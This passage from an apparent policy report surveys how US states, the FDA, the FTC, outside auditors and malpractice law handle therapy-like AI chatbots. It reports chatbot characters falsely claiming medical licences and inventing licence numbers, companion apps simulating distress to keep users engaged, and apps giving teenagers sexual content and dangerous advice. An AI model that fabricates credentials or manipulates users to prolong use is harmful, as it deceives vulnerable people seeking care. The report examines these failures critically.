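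The test doesn't show how often ordinary users meet such claims, because the reporter chose or created doctor characters and then asked for their licences. Replika's character said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Unlike someone who writes that instruction, a user who finds Dr. Jenna, a character with 37,000 listed connections, may not know that the doctor is invented.

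In an unusually frank explanation, Kindroid told White that when a user asks a physician character for a licence number, the model makes up a plausible one, just as it would invent a patient's history, and that it has no access to the medical board's register. This is probably accurate, and it suggests that the fix is fairly simple, because general assistants already refused such requests. Replika said it had taken measures in response to the concerns raised in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, which is some evidence that one case can change the behaviour of companies that aren't party to it. But the prediction that operators would quickly stop their chatbots from claiming to be licensed had not come true by June.

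### What the new state laws ban

Pennsylvania sued under an old statute, but many legislatures have written new ones. Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) counts more than 70 bills on AI chatbots in 36 states in the first quarter of 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois and Nevada, which acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, which followed in 2026.

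Laws called "bans" do very different things. Some forbid companies to provide therapy by chatbot, while others forbid them only to say that they do. The table compares five of the seven with California's Assembly Bill 489, which concerns titles. The last column is an interpretation, since courts have not settled the scope of these laws.

| State | Who is bound | What a chatbot company may not do | Is a companion bot covered if it claims no credentials? |
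|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (HB 1806) | Individuals, companies and licensed therapists | Provide, advertise or offer therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct | Possibly, if its conversations count as therapy |
| Nevada (AB 406) | AI providers, with separate rules for professionals | Offer a system specifically programmed to give mental health care, or claim that a system can give it | Probably not |
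| Tennessee (SB 1580) | Developers and deployers | Present a system as a qualified mental health professional | No |
| California (AB 489) | Developers and deployers | Use terms that falsely imply a health care licence | No |
| Colorado (HB 26-1195) | Licensed therapists, and anyone who makes claims about an AI system | Claim that a system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist | Mostly not |
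| Vermont | Companies and other entities | Provide, advertise or offer mental health services without a mental health professional, outside approved research | Possibly, if its conversations count as mental health services |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) is one of the broadest laws. It is meant to protect consumers from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, and "improve" could cover even the second of the three conversations above. But the act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The maker of a companion app will claim this exemption, and the state would have to prove that it does not apply.

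Vermont's law is similar in form. Digital Health Insights reports that it bars companies from offering mental health services to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of approved research. Nevada's wording is narrower. A general companion chatbot that ends up counselling users was not "specifically programmed" to do so, so Nevada's law poses a greater legal risk to the operator of a therapy app than to the operator of Character.AI, unless a character claims to be a therapist.

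California first restricted the titles AI products can use, then the clinical work they can do. AB 489, in force since January 2026, lets the health licensing boards act against developers whose products use protected terms. A newer law, AB 1979, bars AI from independently performing licensed clinical functions, according to Legal 500. It also makes businesses that offer consumers "health care chatbots" follow the state's medical confidentiality law. Other states have protected particular professions. Oregon reserves nursing titles for humans, and Cooley reports that Delaware forbids any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as doctor or registered nurse, holding a medical licence or practising medicine.

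### A closer look at Colorado

Colorado's law differs substantially from how it has been described. Representative Gretchen Rydin, one of its sponsors, said it prohibits using AI to provide therapy independently and requires a licensed human to deliver all psychotherapy. Another sponsor, Senator Judy Amabile, said in a statement from the Colorado House Democrats that legislators could not let chatbots replace certified mental health providers.

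The text allows licensed therapists to use AI to schedule appointments, keep records or track a client's progress, but they remain responsible for checking its output. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with a client unless they take part in the conversation as it happens, and reading it afterwards is not enough. A therapist who breaks these rules violates the licensing statute and can face discipline from a board.

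Colorado's bill treats companies without a licence much more lightly. They may not state or imply that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to a therapist's services, or say that the chatbot provides psychotherapy. The bill does not prohibit them from letting a chatbot hold therapeutic conversations, although the state's older rules on unlicensed practice may still apply. The bill's section on companies is part of the state's consumer protection law and sets no fine of its own.

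Colorado's new law could restrict even the best-supervised products. The clinicians behind Limbic's Unpacked supervise every patient's treatment but don't sit in on every conversation. A Colorado therapist who supervised patients that way would appear to break the law. An exemption for products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, may not help, because it covers only products that do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. Meanwhile, a companion app with no clinician could keep talking to the same patient, as long as it never called itself therapy.

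One Colorado rule, which fits companion bots better than most, bars anyone from leading a reasonable user to believe that a chatbot keeps secrets as a therapist does. The rule covers the chatbot's own output as well as advertising, so an operator could break it if a character promises "this stays between us." But wellness tools are exempt from the whole section of the law if they do not treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Read literally, the exemption could allow such a tool to make the same false promise as long as it carries the disclaimer.

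### Fines and enforcement

Illinois can impose civil penalties of up to $10,000, according to Ceriotti and Fowler, two lawyers who summarised the act for mental health professionals. Nevada's maximum is $15,000 per violation. The effect on a chatbot company depends largely on what counts as a violation. In Illinois, the operator of a character like Emilie would owe at most $10,000 if the character counted as a single violation, but up to $455 million if each of 45,500 interactions counted separately. A large company could ignore a $10,000 penalty, and no court is likely to approve $455 million for one character.

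New York's Senate Bill S7263A would avoid part of this problem by allowing the attorney general to seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year. Operators also could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, which is the defence Character.AI is using in Pennsylvania. The Senate passed the bill on May 26, 2026, after dropping a provision that would have let individuals sue, and sent it to the Assembly. New York was not among the seven states on Ruder's list in November.

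So far, the threat of fines has mattered more than actual fines. Pennsylvania asked for an order, and Texas was still investigating a year after the Consumer Federation's complaint. One practical advantage of the older licensing statutes over the new ones is that an injunction applies to the company's future conduct, and a court can punish the company for violating it.

### The free-speech objection

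Any law that restricts what a chatbot may say must comply with the First Amendment's limits on regulating speech. Bans on false titles are fairly likely to be upheld, since the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. But a court order that barred every character purporting to be a health professional could go too far, because it would also bar a surgeon in a hospital drama that a user is writing. An order against false claims to hold a real state licence would protect patients nearly as well and restrict less fiction.

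Bans on providing therapy are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges because therapy consists of talk. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court decided a related question in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose only method is conversation, argued that the state was censoring her. The justices ruled eight to one that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts had applied too lenient a test.

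The Chiles decision makes it harder for a state to defend a ban by calling therapy conduct instead of speech. A chatbot company could argue that if a counsellor's words to a client are protected, a law against therapeutic conversation also restricts protected speech. But Colorado lost because it allowed counsellors to express one view and forbade the other, and a law that requires a licence for all psychotherapy does not favour either view. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. Chiles had a licence, and the court did not decide whether a state may require one.

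With chatbots, it is also unclear whose speech the output is. The company did not choose the words, and the model has no rights. Users may have the better claim, because the First Amendment protects people's freedom to receive information. A narrow law has the best chance of surviving all these arguments. This gives legislators a reason to prefer title laws, even though these laws do the least to regulate the conversation itself.

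### Federal preemption

Congress could also override these laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also asks for a proposal that Congress could enact to override conflicting state laws. As Cooley explains, the order does not itself cancel any state law.

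Supporters of preemption reasonably object to the patchwork of state laws. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide may have to treat the same response as therapy in Illinois, as a wellness tool in Colorado and as unregulated in a third state. A single federal rule would be easier to follow, and a strict one would also protect people in states that have not acted. But the federal government does not license therapists and has no national board that could take over that work. If Congress removed the state laws without providing an enforcer, users would lose the protection those laws provide.

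Pennsylvania's approach may be the hardest for Congress to preempt. Its Medical Practice Act is a general law that applies to anyone who claims to be a doctor, whereas the Illinois and Nevada laws name artificial intelligence, which makes them easier to preempt. To protect Character.AI from the Pennsylvania suit, Congress would have to exempt chatbots from a rule that applies to all people.

### People who would lose help

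The most practical objection to the bans is that they take chatbots away from the uninsured and others who use them because they can't get a therapist, without giving these people a counsellor instead. For them, a mediocre conversation may be better than nothing, and a structured CBT exercise may be much better.

The bans also fall most heavily on products that are open about their purpose. Ash, an app built for AI therapy, stopped serving users in Illinois after the state's law took effect and complained that general chatbots could keep operating. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the weakness is real. An Illinois resident who loses access to a therapy app can send the same message to ChatGPT. The operator of a dedicated app can at least design it for one purpose, hire clinicians and screen out people for whom it is unsafe.

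Defenders of the bans can reply that nobody has shown most of these apps to work without the close supervision that Therabot had in its trial. States also require human therapists to be licensed even where there are too few of them, because a shortage does not make an incompetent therapist safe. The research exceptions in Colorado and Vermont let companies gather better evidence, but neither creates a way to sell the product once the evidence is good.

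The objection is much weaker against title laws, because people can still talk to a company's characters after it stops them from claiming medical licences they don't have. The divorced man could still talk at two in the morning, but he would have one less reason to believe that a doctor was looking after him.

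## Government approval, outside audits and required reports

In its case, Pennsylvania treats a chatbot as a person posing as a doctor. A government can also treat a chatbot as a product and require the company to show that it is safe and works before selling it. The FDA already does this for medical devices, including some software, but most chatbots that people use for emotional support never go through its review.

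### How intended use decides what the FDA reviews

Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA can infer that intent from a company's statements, the product's design, or how the company distributes it, according to the agency's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). A company that advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore normally needs the FDA's authorisation, while a company that advertises an identical chatbot as a way to unwind after a hard day probably doesn't, even though a depressed customer could have the same conversation with either.

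The second company has several ways to stay outside the rules. Congress excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to disease (Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026)). The FDA also has a lenient policy for low-risk products intended only for "general wellness" (Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026)). These products may claim to promote relaxation or manage stress (Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026)). Finally, the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that is legally a device, such as software that offers people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" for moments of anxiety.

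Companion apps usually make no health claims, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview. The agency could still argue that an app that scores its users' depression every week is a medical device, however it is advertised, because an app's design is evidence of its maker's intent. That argument would be much harder to make about an app that only provides companionship.

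At an FDA hearing in November 2025, Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company that makes the chatbot Ash, said that well-designed wellness chatbots are low risk and that existing rules are enough for them. His company repeatedly tells users that Ash can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, argued that the distinction between wellness and treatment is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She is probably right about the users, since a disclaimer doesn't change who downloads an app. But the FDA could not review all of the tens of thousands of mental health apps on the market.

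### Whether the FDA has authorised a therapy chatbot

The FDA has not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. A spokesperson for the federal health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that none used generative AI. Innolitics describes a possible exception outside mental health, a cleared device from UpDoc. It talks to patients through a voice agent, but the AI's role is limited. By late 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices of older kinds, most available only on prescription.

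A therapy chatbot could take one of three FDA routes to the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires independent proof that they are safe and effective. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route. Once it is on the market, competitors can use the 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to it. Zuckerman opposes 510(k) review for therapy chatbots and wants randomised trials. If the FDA authorised the first chatbot on weak evidence, developers of later ones could use it as their point of comparison.

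Limbic's Unpacked reaches patients by another route, the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Under the pilot, the agency can agree not to enforce certain requirements while a company offers its device within a new Medicare payment programme. The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient care and must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA suggests that companies report harmful events and new risks regularly, such as every six months, and expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. It plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety.

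Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The pilot lets the FDA regularly see how an unauthorised product performs with real patients. In return, companies may ask the FDA to waive rules, including those requiring informed consent for research and review by an ethics board, which are significant protections for depressed patients to lose.

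### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice does not bind the agency, to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would treat major depression in adults who have no therapist. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members thought the chatbot could shorten waits and track symptoms more consistently, but worried that it could miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or encourage dependence.

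The members wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used. They also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, so that participants would resemble real patients. Researchers would measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, and count how often the chatbot failed to recognise a dangerous situation. Clinicians would oversee initial testing. After release, the company would monitor for declining performance and overuse, and the label would warn against excessive use. Therapists have a related duty to end treatment that no longer helps, but with a warning label the patient decides whether to stop.

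The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and extending it to several conditions. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that panel members seemed taken aback by the questions. They considered all three changes much riskier. They would consider nonprescription use only for people with mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed, and they wanted far stronger evidence before anyone aged 21 or under used such a device.

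The chair had said at the start that the meeting would not cover widely available general chatbots. The committee therefore set demanding conditions for a prescription product that does not yet exist. By RAND's estimate, 8.2 million young people were already asking unreviewed chatbots for advice.

Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, proposed credentialing chatbots somewhat like clinicians. Reviewers would assess the development team, read transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep checking quality. Another speaker described an app in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or danger. A committee member asked how regulators could stop a company from meeting such a requirement with too few staff. The speaker replied that the law should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold them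 accountable.

### Testing a chatbot like a trainee clinician

In August 2026 the FDA published a proposal similar to Areán's in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper has no legal force, and the agency left open whether it would need new powers to carry out the ideas in it.

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. The first measures how active the software is. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes four levels: the software gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The agency may also treat functions for patients as riskier than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake (Applied Clinical Trials,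 *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

These axes fit software that orders a drug better than they fit a chatbot that provides company. A chatbot that listens and sympathises gives no instructions, so it would rank low on activity. It may also never produce an output that anyone could call wrong. If the divorced man grows dependent on it, the harm comes from the whole relationship.

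The proposed assessment has two parts. Benchmarking would test clinical knowledge, reasoning, safety, communication, and whether the device works for different kinds of patients. "Clinical confirmation" would then check performance in real or realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options ranging from running the software on old patient records, through sessions with standardised patients (actors), to a randomised trial. The company would choose a method proportionate to the risk and justify its choice. A session with an actor would reveal a lot about a therapy chatbot's skill but almost nothing about whether patients become dependent on it.

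The FDA would test the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Limbic's results support this choice, since its software made four different models perform much more alike. But a device maker may depend on another company that updates the underlying model whenever it likes.

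The FDA suggests dealing with such changes by repeating the benchmarks against the original passing scores, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. A company could also submit a plan for expected changes, so it would not need a new application for each one. Model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models.

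The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would get useful products to patients sooner. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice, and that it might need new powers to carry out the monitoring. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected at the 2025 meeting that the agency too often approves products first and looks at the problems later. Zuckerman doubted that the FDA had enough staff to read the monitoring results.

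The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using two axes but wants the agency to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The nonprofit Generation Patient wants more oversight of companion chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. For users of companion apps, this disagreement matters more than any detail of the competency tests, because the tests can't help them if their chatbot isn't required to take one.

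Responses were similarly split when the FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in use. Patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements, Healthcare Dive reported. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and specify which health AI products it oversees. The deadline for comments was December 1, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

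### Utah's staged approval

Utah is testing approval in stages with a much simpler medical task. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

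This design is good at finding common mistakes. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one occurs among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance that one occurs among the first 500. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chances fall to about 10% and 39%. Missing rare mistakes may be an acceptable risk with skin treatments, because patients can usually see a bad reaction and stop.

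Therapy would need different stages. A physician can judge an acne prescription when the AI writes it, but nobody can tell from one good session whether a client will be dependent on the chatbot in six months. A popular app that signed up 500 people in its first weekend would reach the lightest level of review before anyone had used it for a week. The stages would therefore have to be based on months of use as well as the number of patients.

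A clinician might, for example, review every session of the first 100 patients for six months. With one 20-minute session a week per patient, that would be about 870 hours of conversation, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person. The clinician would also need regular questionnaire scores and some way to contact people who left, who may include those who got worse. Later samples would have to follow the same patients over time, because a weekly selection of unrelated sessions could look excellent even if one user was gradually ceasing to see friends.

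Utah's strictest stage has no practical equivalent in live conversation. A physician can hold a prescription for an hour, but a clinician who approved each of a chatbot's replies would have to sit in on the session. Colorado now requires something close to that of licensed therapists who use AI.

### Crisis protocols and reports to the state

Because most chatbots need no approval, some legislatures have imposed duties on operators after release. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some other products but arguably includes general assistants. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis line, and must publish its details. If they know that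 a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

From July 1, 2027, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals they made and describes their protocols. The office will post the data online. The law doesn't give the office power to fine anyone, but people injured by a violation can sue for a court order against the operator and for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

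The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports 40,000 one year and 60,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, its software may be detecting distress better, or it may have started showing the crisis line to users who show little sign of distress. The figure leaves out people in danger whom the software missed, which is what the FDA's advisers most needed to know about safety. It also doesn't measure dependence. An early version of the bill would have restricted reward techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators dropped that provision.

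New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol. Operators must remind all users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Operators don't have to file regular reports, so the state would have to discover violations itself, perhaps by testing the chatbot as Pennsylvania's investigator did.

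Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to the boundary norms. It forbids operators to use manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, such as prompting the user to return for companionship or simulating distress when the user wants to leave. Simulating distress resembles the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Operators must also publish their crisis protocols and the number of referrals they make. The attorney general and injured users can enforce the law. Oregon's companion law, Senate Bill 1546, takes effect on the same day and also lets users sue.

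### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can obtain records that no state report contains. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, enforce age limits, approve characters, and make money from engagement, which creates a conflict of interest that state reports do not cover.

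The public may wait a long time for the answers. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, but its staff did not publish their report until September 2024. A company could replace the model behind its companion app several times in that period.

The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to enforcement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The investigation is about AI safety more generally, so it may reveal little about therapy-like conversations. But if it ends in a settlement, the FTC could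 require regular outside assessments, as it has in privacy cases.

The table compares what these measures reveal and who gets to see it.

| Measure | What it makes visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | Test and trial results, then reports of injuries and malfunctions | The FDA, with some information for the public |
| TEMPO pilot | Patients' outcomes, harmful events and new risks | The FDA |
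| California SB 243 | Crisis protocols and, from July 2027, yearly numbers of referrals | The public and the Office of Suicide Prevention |
| New York's companion law | The fact that the user is talking to software | Users |
| Washington HB 2225 | Crisis protocols and numbers of referrals | The public |
| FTC orders of 2025 | Safety testing, age checks and income from engagement | The FTC, and the public if it publishes a report |
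| FTC subpoenas of 2026 | Reportedly, safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies | The FTC |

### Tests from outside the company

Outside testers can open an account and publish what they find without the operator's permission, so parents and legislators can read their assessments without waiting for a regulator. In 2025, Common Sense Media worked with researchers at Stanford to assess Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. The testers posed as teenagers and received sexual content and dangerous advice. They rated the apps an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

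These testers see only what a user sees, so they could not explain the missing alerts in their later tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Operators can also object that the testers' prompts were unlike ordinary use, and nobody outside the company has the records to check whether that is true.

Clinical benchmarks make tests easier to repeat. Spring Health, a mental health care company, developed an open benchmark for suicide risk called VERA-MH. One model plays a user in distress, the chatbot responds, and another model scores the conversation against criteria written with clinicians. Products, and versions of the same product, can then be compared fairly. But a company can train its chatbot to do well on a public test, and Spring Health has a commercial interest in the field it is measuring.

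Simulated conversations, like those in the Harbin study, are also too short to show dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks, about as long as a human therapist takes to get to know a client. It found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have used it more.

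An auditor with access to an operator's records could immediately examine the accounts, with names removed, of people who have used a chatbot for a year. The auditor could check whether they spent more hours on it, whether they mentioned friends less often, and whether the chatbot's replies changed. At the FDA's 2025 hearing, two speakers from MIT made a more limited proposal, that the agency require an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test models on simulated crises. This would protect users' privacy much better, but it would not show what happens in users' real relationships with chatbots.

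### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two makers of general assistants have recently given outsiders much deeper access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to Anthropic employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

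OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations work within scopes agreed with OpenAI and publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's staff are at Anthropic under an agreement with the company they examine, and no law obliges Anthropic to renew it. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is generous because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them home.

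The access is still far better than what Common Sense Media had. An assessor inside the company could, in principle, find out why an alert never reached a parent. Whether anyone looks will depend on the scope of the assessment, and none of these organisations specialises in mental health care. Even an excellent assessment of whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control could give a clinician no information about users' dependence on it. The agreements also do not cover Character.AI, Replika or other companion apps, which have the strongest commercial reasons to encourage attachment.

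### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories to have private firms measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system on a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

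Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much payment mattered compared with random assignment or the repeated measurements. Repeating a measurement is also much easier for smokestack pollution than for a therapeutic relationship.

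Familiarity with a company may bias auditors even when money doesn't. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Some of those factories may have improved. But assessors who spend months among a company's employees could also come to share their view of what is normal, and they have a reason to stay on good terms if the company decides whether to invite them back.

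A state could apply the Gujarat method to chatbots by charging every operator a fee, assigning the auditors itself, and replacing them every few years. It could also have a second team of clinicians reread some of the conversations the auditors reviewed. This would cost more than voluntary access and burden small operators most, but it would also cover companies that would never volunteer for an audit.

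### When an audit can force a change

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a factory. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish their findings and recommend changes, but they can't order a company to retrain a model or withdraw it. Publicity may be enough to make a company act when a finding is alarming and easy to understand, such as that a chatbot helped a teenager plan a suicide. A finding that adults talk to a chatbot for longer each month is less likely to embarrass a company, and some investors would welcome the increase.

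The effect of such a report therefore depends on whether the conduct it describes is illegal. If an auditor found in January 2027 that a companion app pretended to be heartbroken when teenagers tried to leave, Washington's attorney general could use that finding in a lawsuit. If the app did the same to the divorced man, it would probably not violate any of the three states' rules, as long as it had a crisis protocol and reminded him that it was not human.

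## How malpractice liability works and whether it improves care

An injured client can sue a therapist without waiting for an auditor, regulator or licensing board to act. The usual claim is malpractice, which means professional negligence. If the court decides for the client, it can make the therapist or an insurer pay for the injury, but it can't take away the therapist's licence.

### The four elements

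The client must prove duty, breach, causation and harm, according to the *Counselor Professional Liability Exposure Claim Report* (2024) from CNA, an American insurer, and HPSO, its partner in insuring counsellors.

Duty is usually easy to prove. It begins when the therapist takes the client on, which a consent form or a bill will normally show. Breach means the therapist's work fell below the standard of care. Few jurors know what a competent therapist does when a client mentions suicide, so each side usually hires a therapist to tell them. Notes, messages and bills show what the defendant did.

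Courts have traditionally judged clinicians by what others in their field customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law influence judges, replaced customary care with reasonable care in its statement of the rule. Kaye and Appelbaum (2025) explain in *Medical Malpractice* that this would let expert witnesses rely on research and guidelines that most clinicians have not yet adopted. For example, a therapist sued for not writing a safety plan for a suicidal client could no longer win just by showing that few other therapists in town wrote them. The change was not yet law when they wrote.

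Causation and harm are harder to prove in therapy than in surgery. Most clients were already unwell when they started therapy, and the defence will argue that they would have got worse anyway. This may be one reason Japanese courts accepted 13.3% of the psychiatric claims they decided between 2006 and 2021, compared with 24.2% of all medical claims, according to *Characteristics and trends of medical malpractice claims in Japan*.

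### A sexual relationship and a suicide

HPSO and CNA's *Private practice counselor's unethical conduct leads to lawsuit* describes a counsellor who treated a student for depression and anxiety for four years. He ended the therapy because he thought she was doing well. About six weeks later they began a sexual relationship, although the counselling code requires a five-year wait. Her depression worsened, she left graduate school, and she sued him.

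She produced hundreds of pages of text messages, some from when she was still his client, and subpoenaed his phone records. The messages included late-night conversations and attempts to guilt her into meeting him in bars. Her expert, another counsellor, wrote that the gifts, daily messages and drinks had violated professional boundaries and led to the sexual relationship. The defence had no expert who would support him on the standard of care, so it argued about causation and damages. She claimed losses of more than $8 million. The case settled in mediation and cost the insurer $203,000, not including anything the counsellor paid on behalf of his uninsured practice.

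In a case from the claim report, a 30-year-old woman with long-standing depression often texted her counsellor when she was upset. Some of the messages mentioned suicide, but she told the counsellor she was venting and had no plan to hurt herself. One day she texted that she wanted to die. The counsellor was at a social event, thought the message was like the earlier ones, and didn't reply because the client had an appointment coming up. The client died by suicide that day.

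The claim cost more than $200,000. Experts criticised the counsellor for failing to recognise how serious the message was and not calling the police immediately. The counsellor had a partial defence, since no harm had followed similar messages before, the law doesn't expect therapists to predict perfectly, and nobody could be sure the police would have arrived in time. But a counsellor who lets clients text at any hour needs some arrangement for emergencies.

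The divorced man who texted his therapist 30 times a week would probably never get a lawyer. An expert might well say that answering his texts without a plan fell below the standard of care. But his injury is that he is still depressed and has lost touch with his sister, and he would have to prove that better therapy would have prevented this. Few lawyers who work for a share of the award would pay for experts to prove such a small loss.

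### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

Malpractice law mainly protects clients, but in many states a therapist also has a duty to people a client threatens. The duty comes from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley, California, in October 1969.

According to the complaint by Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name Tarasoff, but Moore could easily have identified her. Moore asked the campus police to help get Poddar committed to a hospital. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then had the police return Moore's letter, ordered Moore's notes destroyed, and told staff not to detain Poddar, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

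A trial judge dismissed the parents' lawsuit, but the Supreme Court of California revived their claim against the therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). People generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or warn others about it, but courts make an exception for those who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. Courts had already held doctors liable to people infected by a patient whose disease the doctor had carelessly failed to diagnose. The majority decided that a therapist's relationship with a patient was also enough to create such a duty.

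Under the ruling, a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Although people often call this a duty to warn, the therapist might instead call the police or take other steps, depending on the case. The court let the parents pursue their claim that someone should have warned Tarasoff, but it did not find that Moore or his colleagues had been negligent. State law protected the therapists from liability for not confining Poddar.

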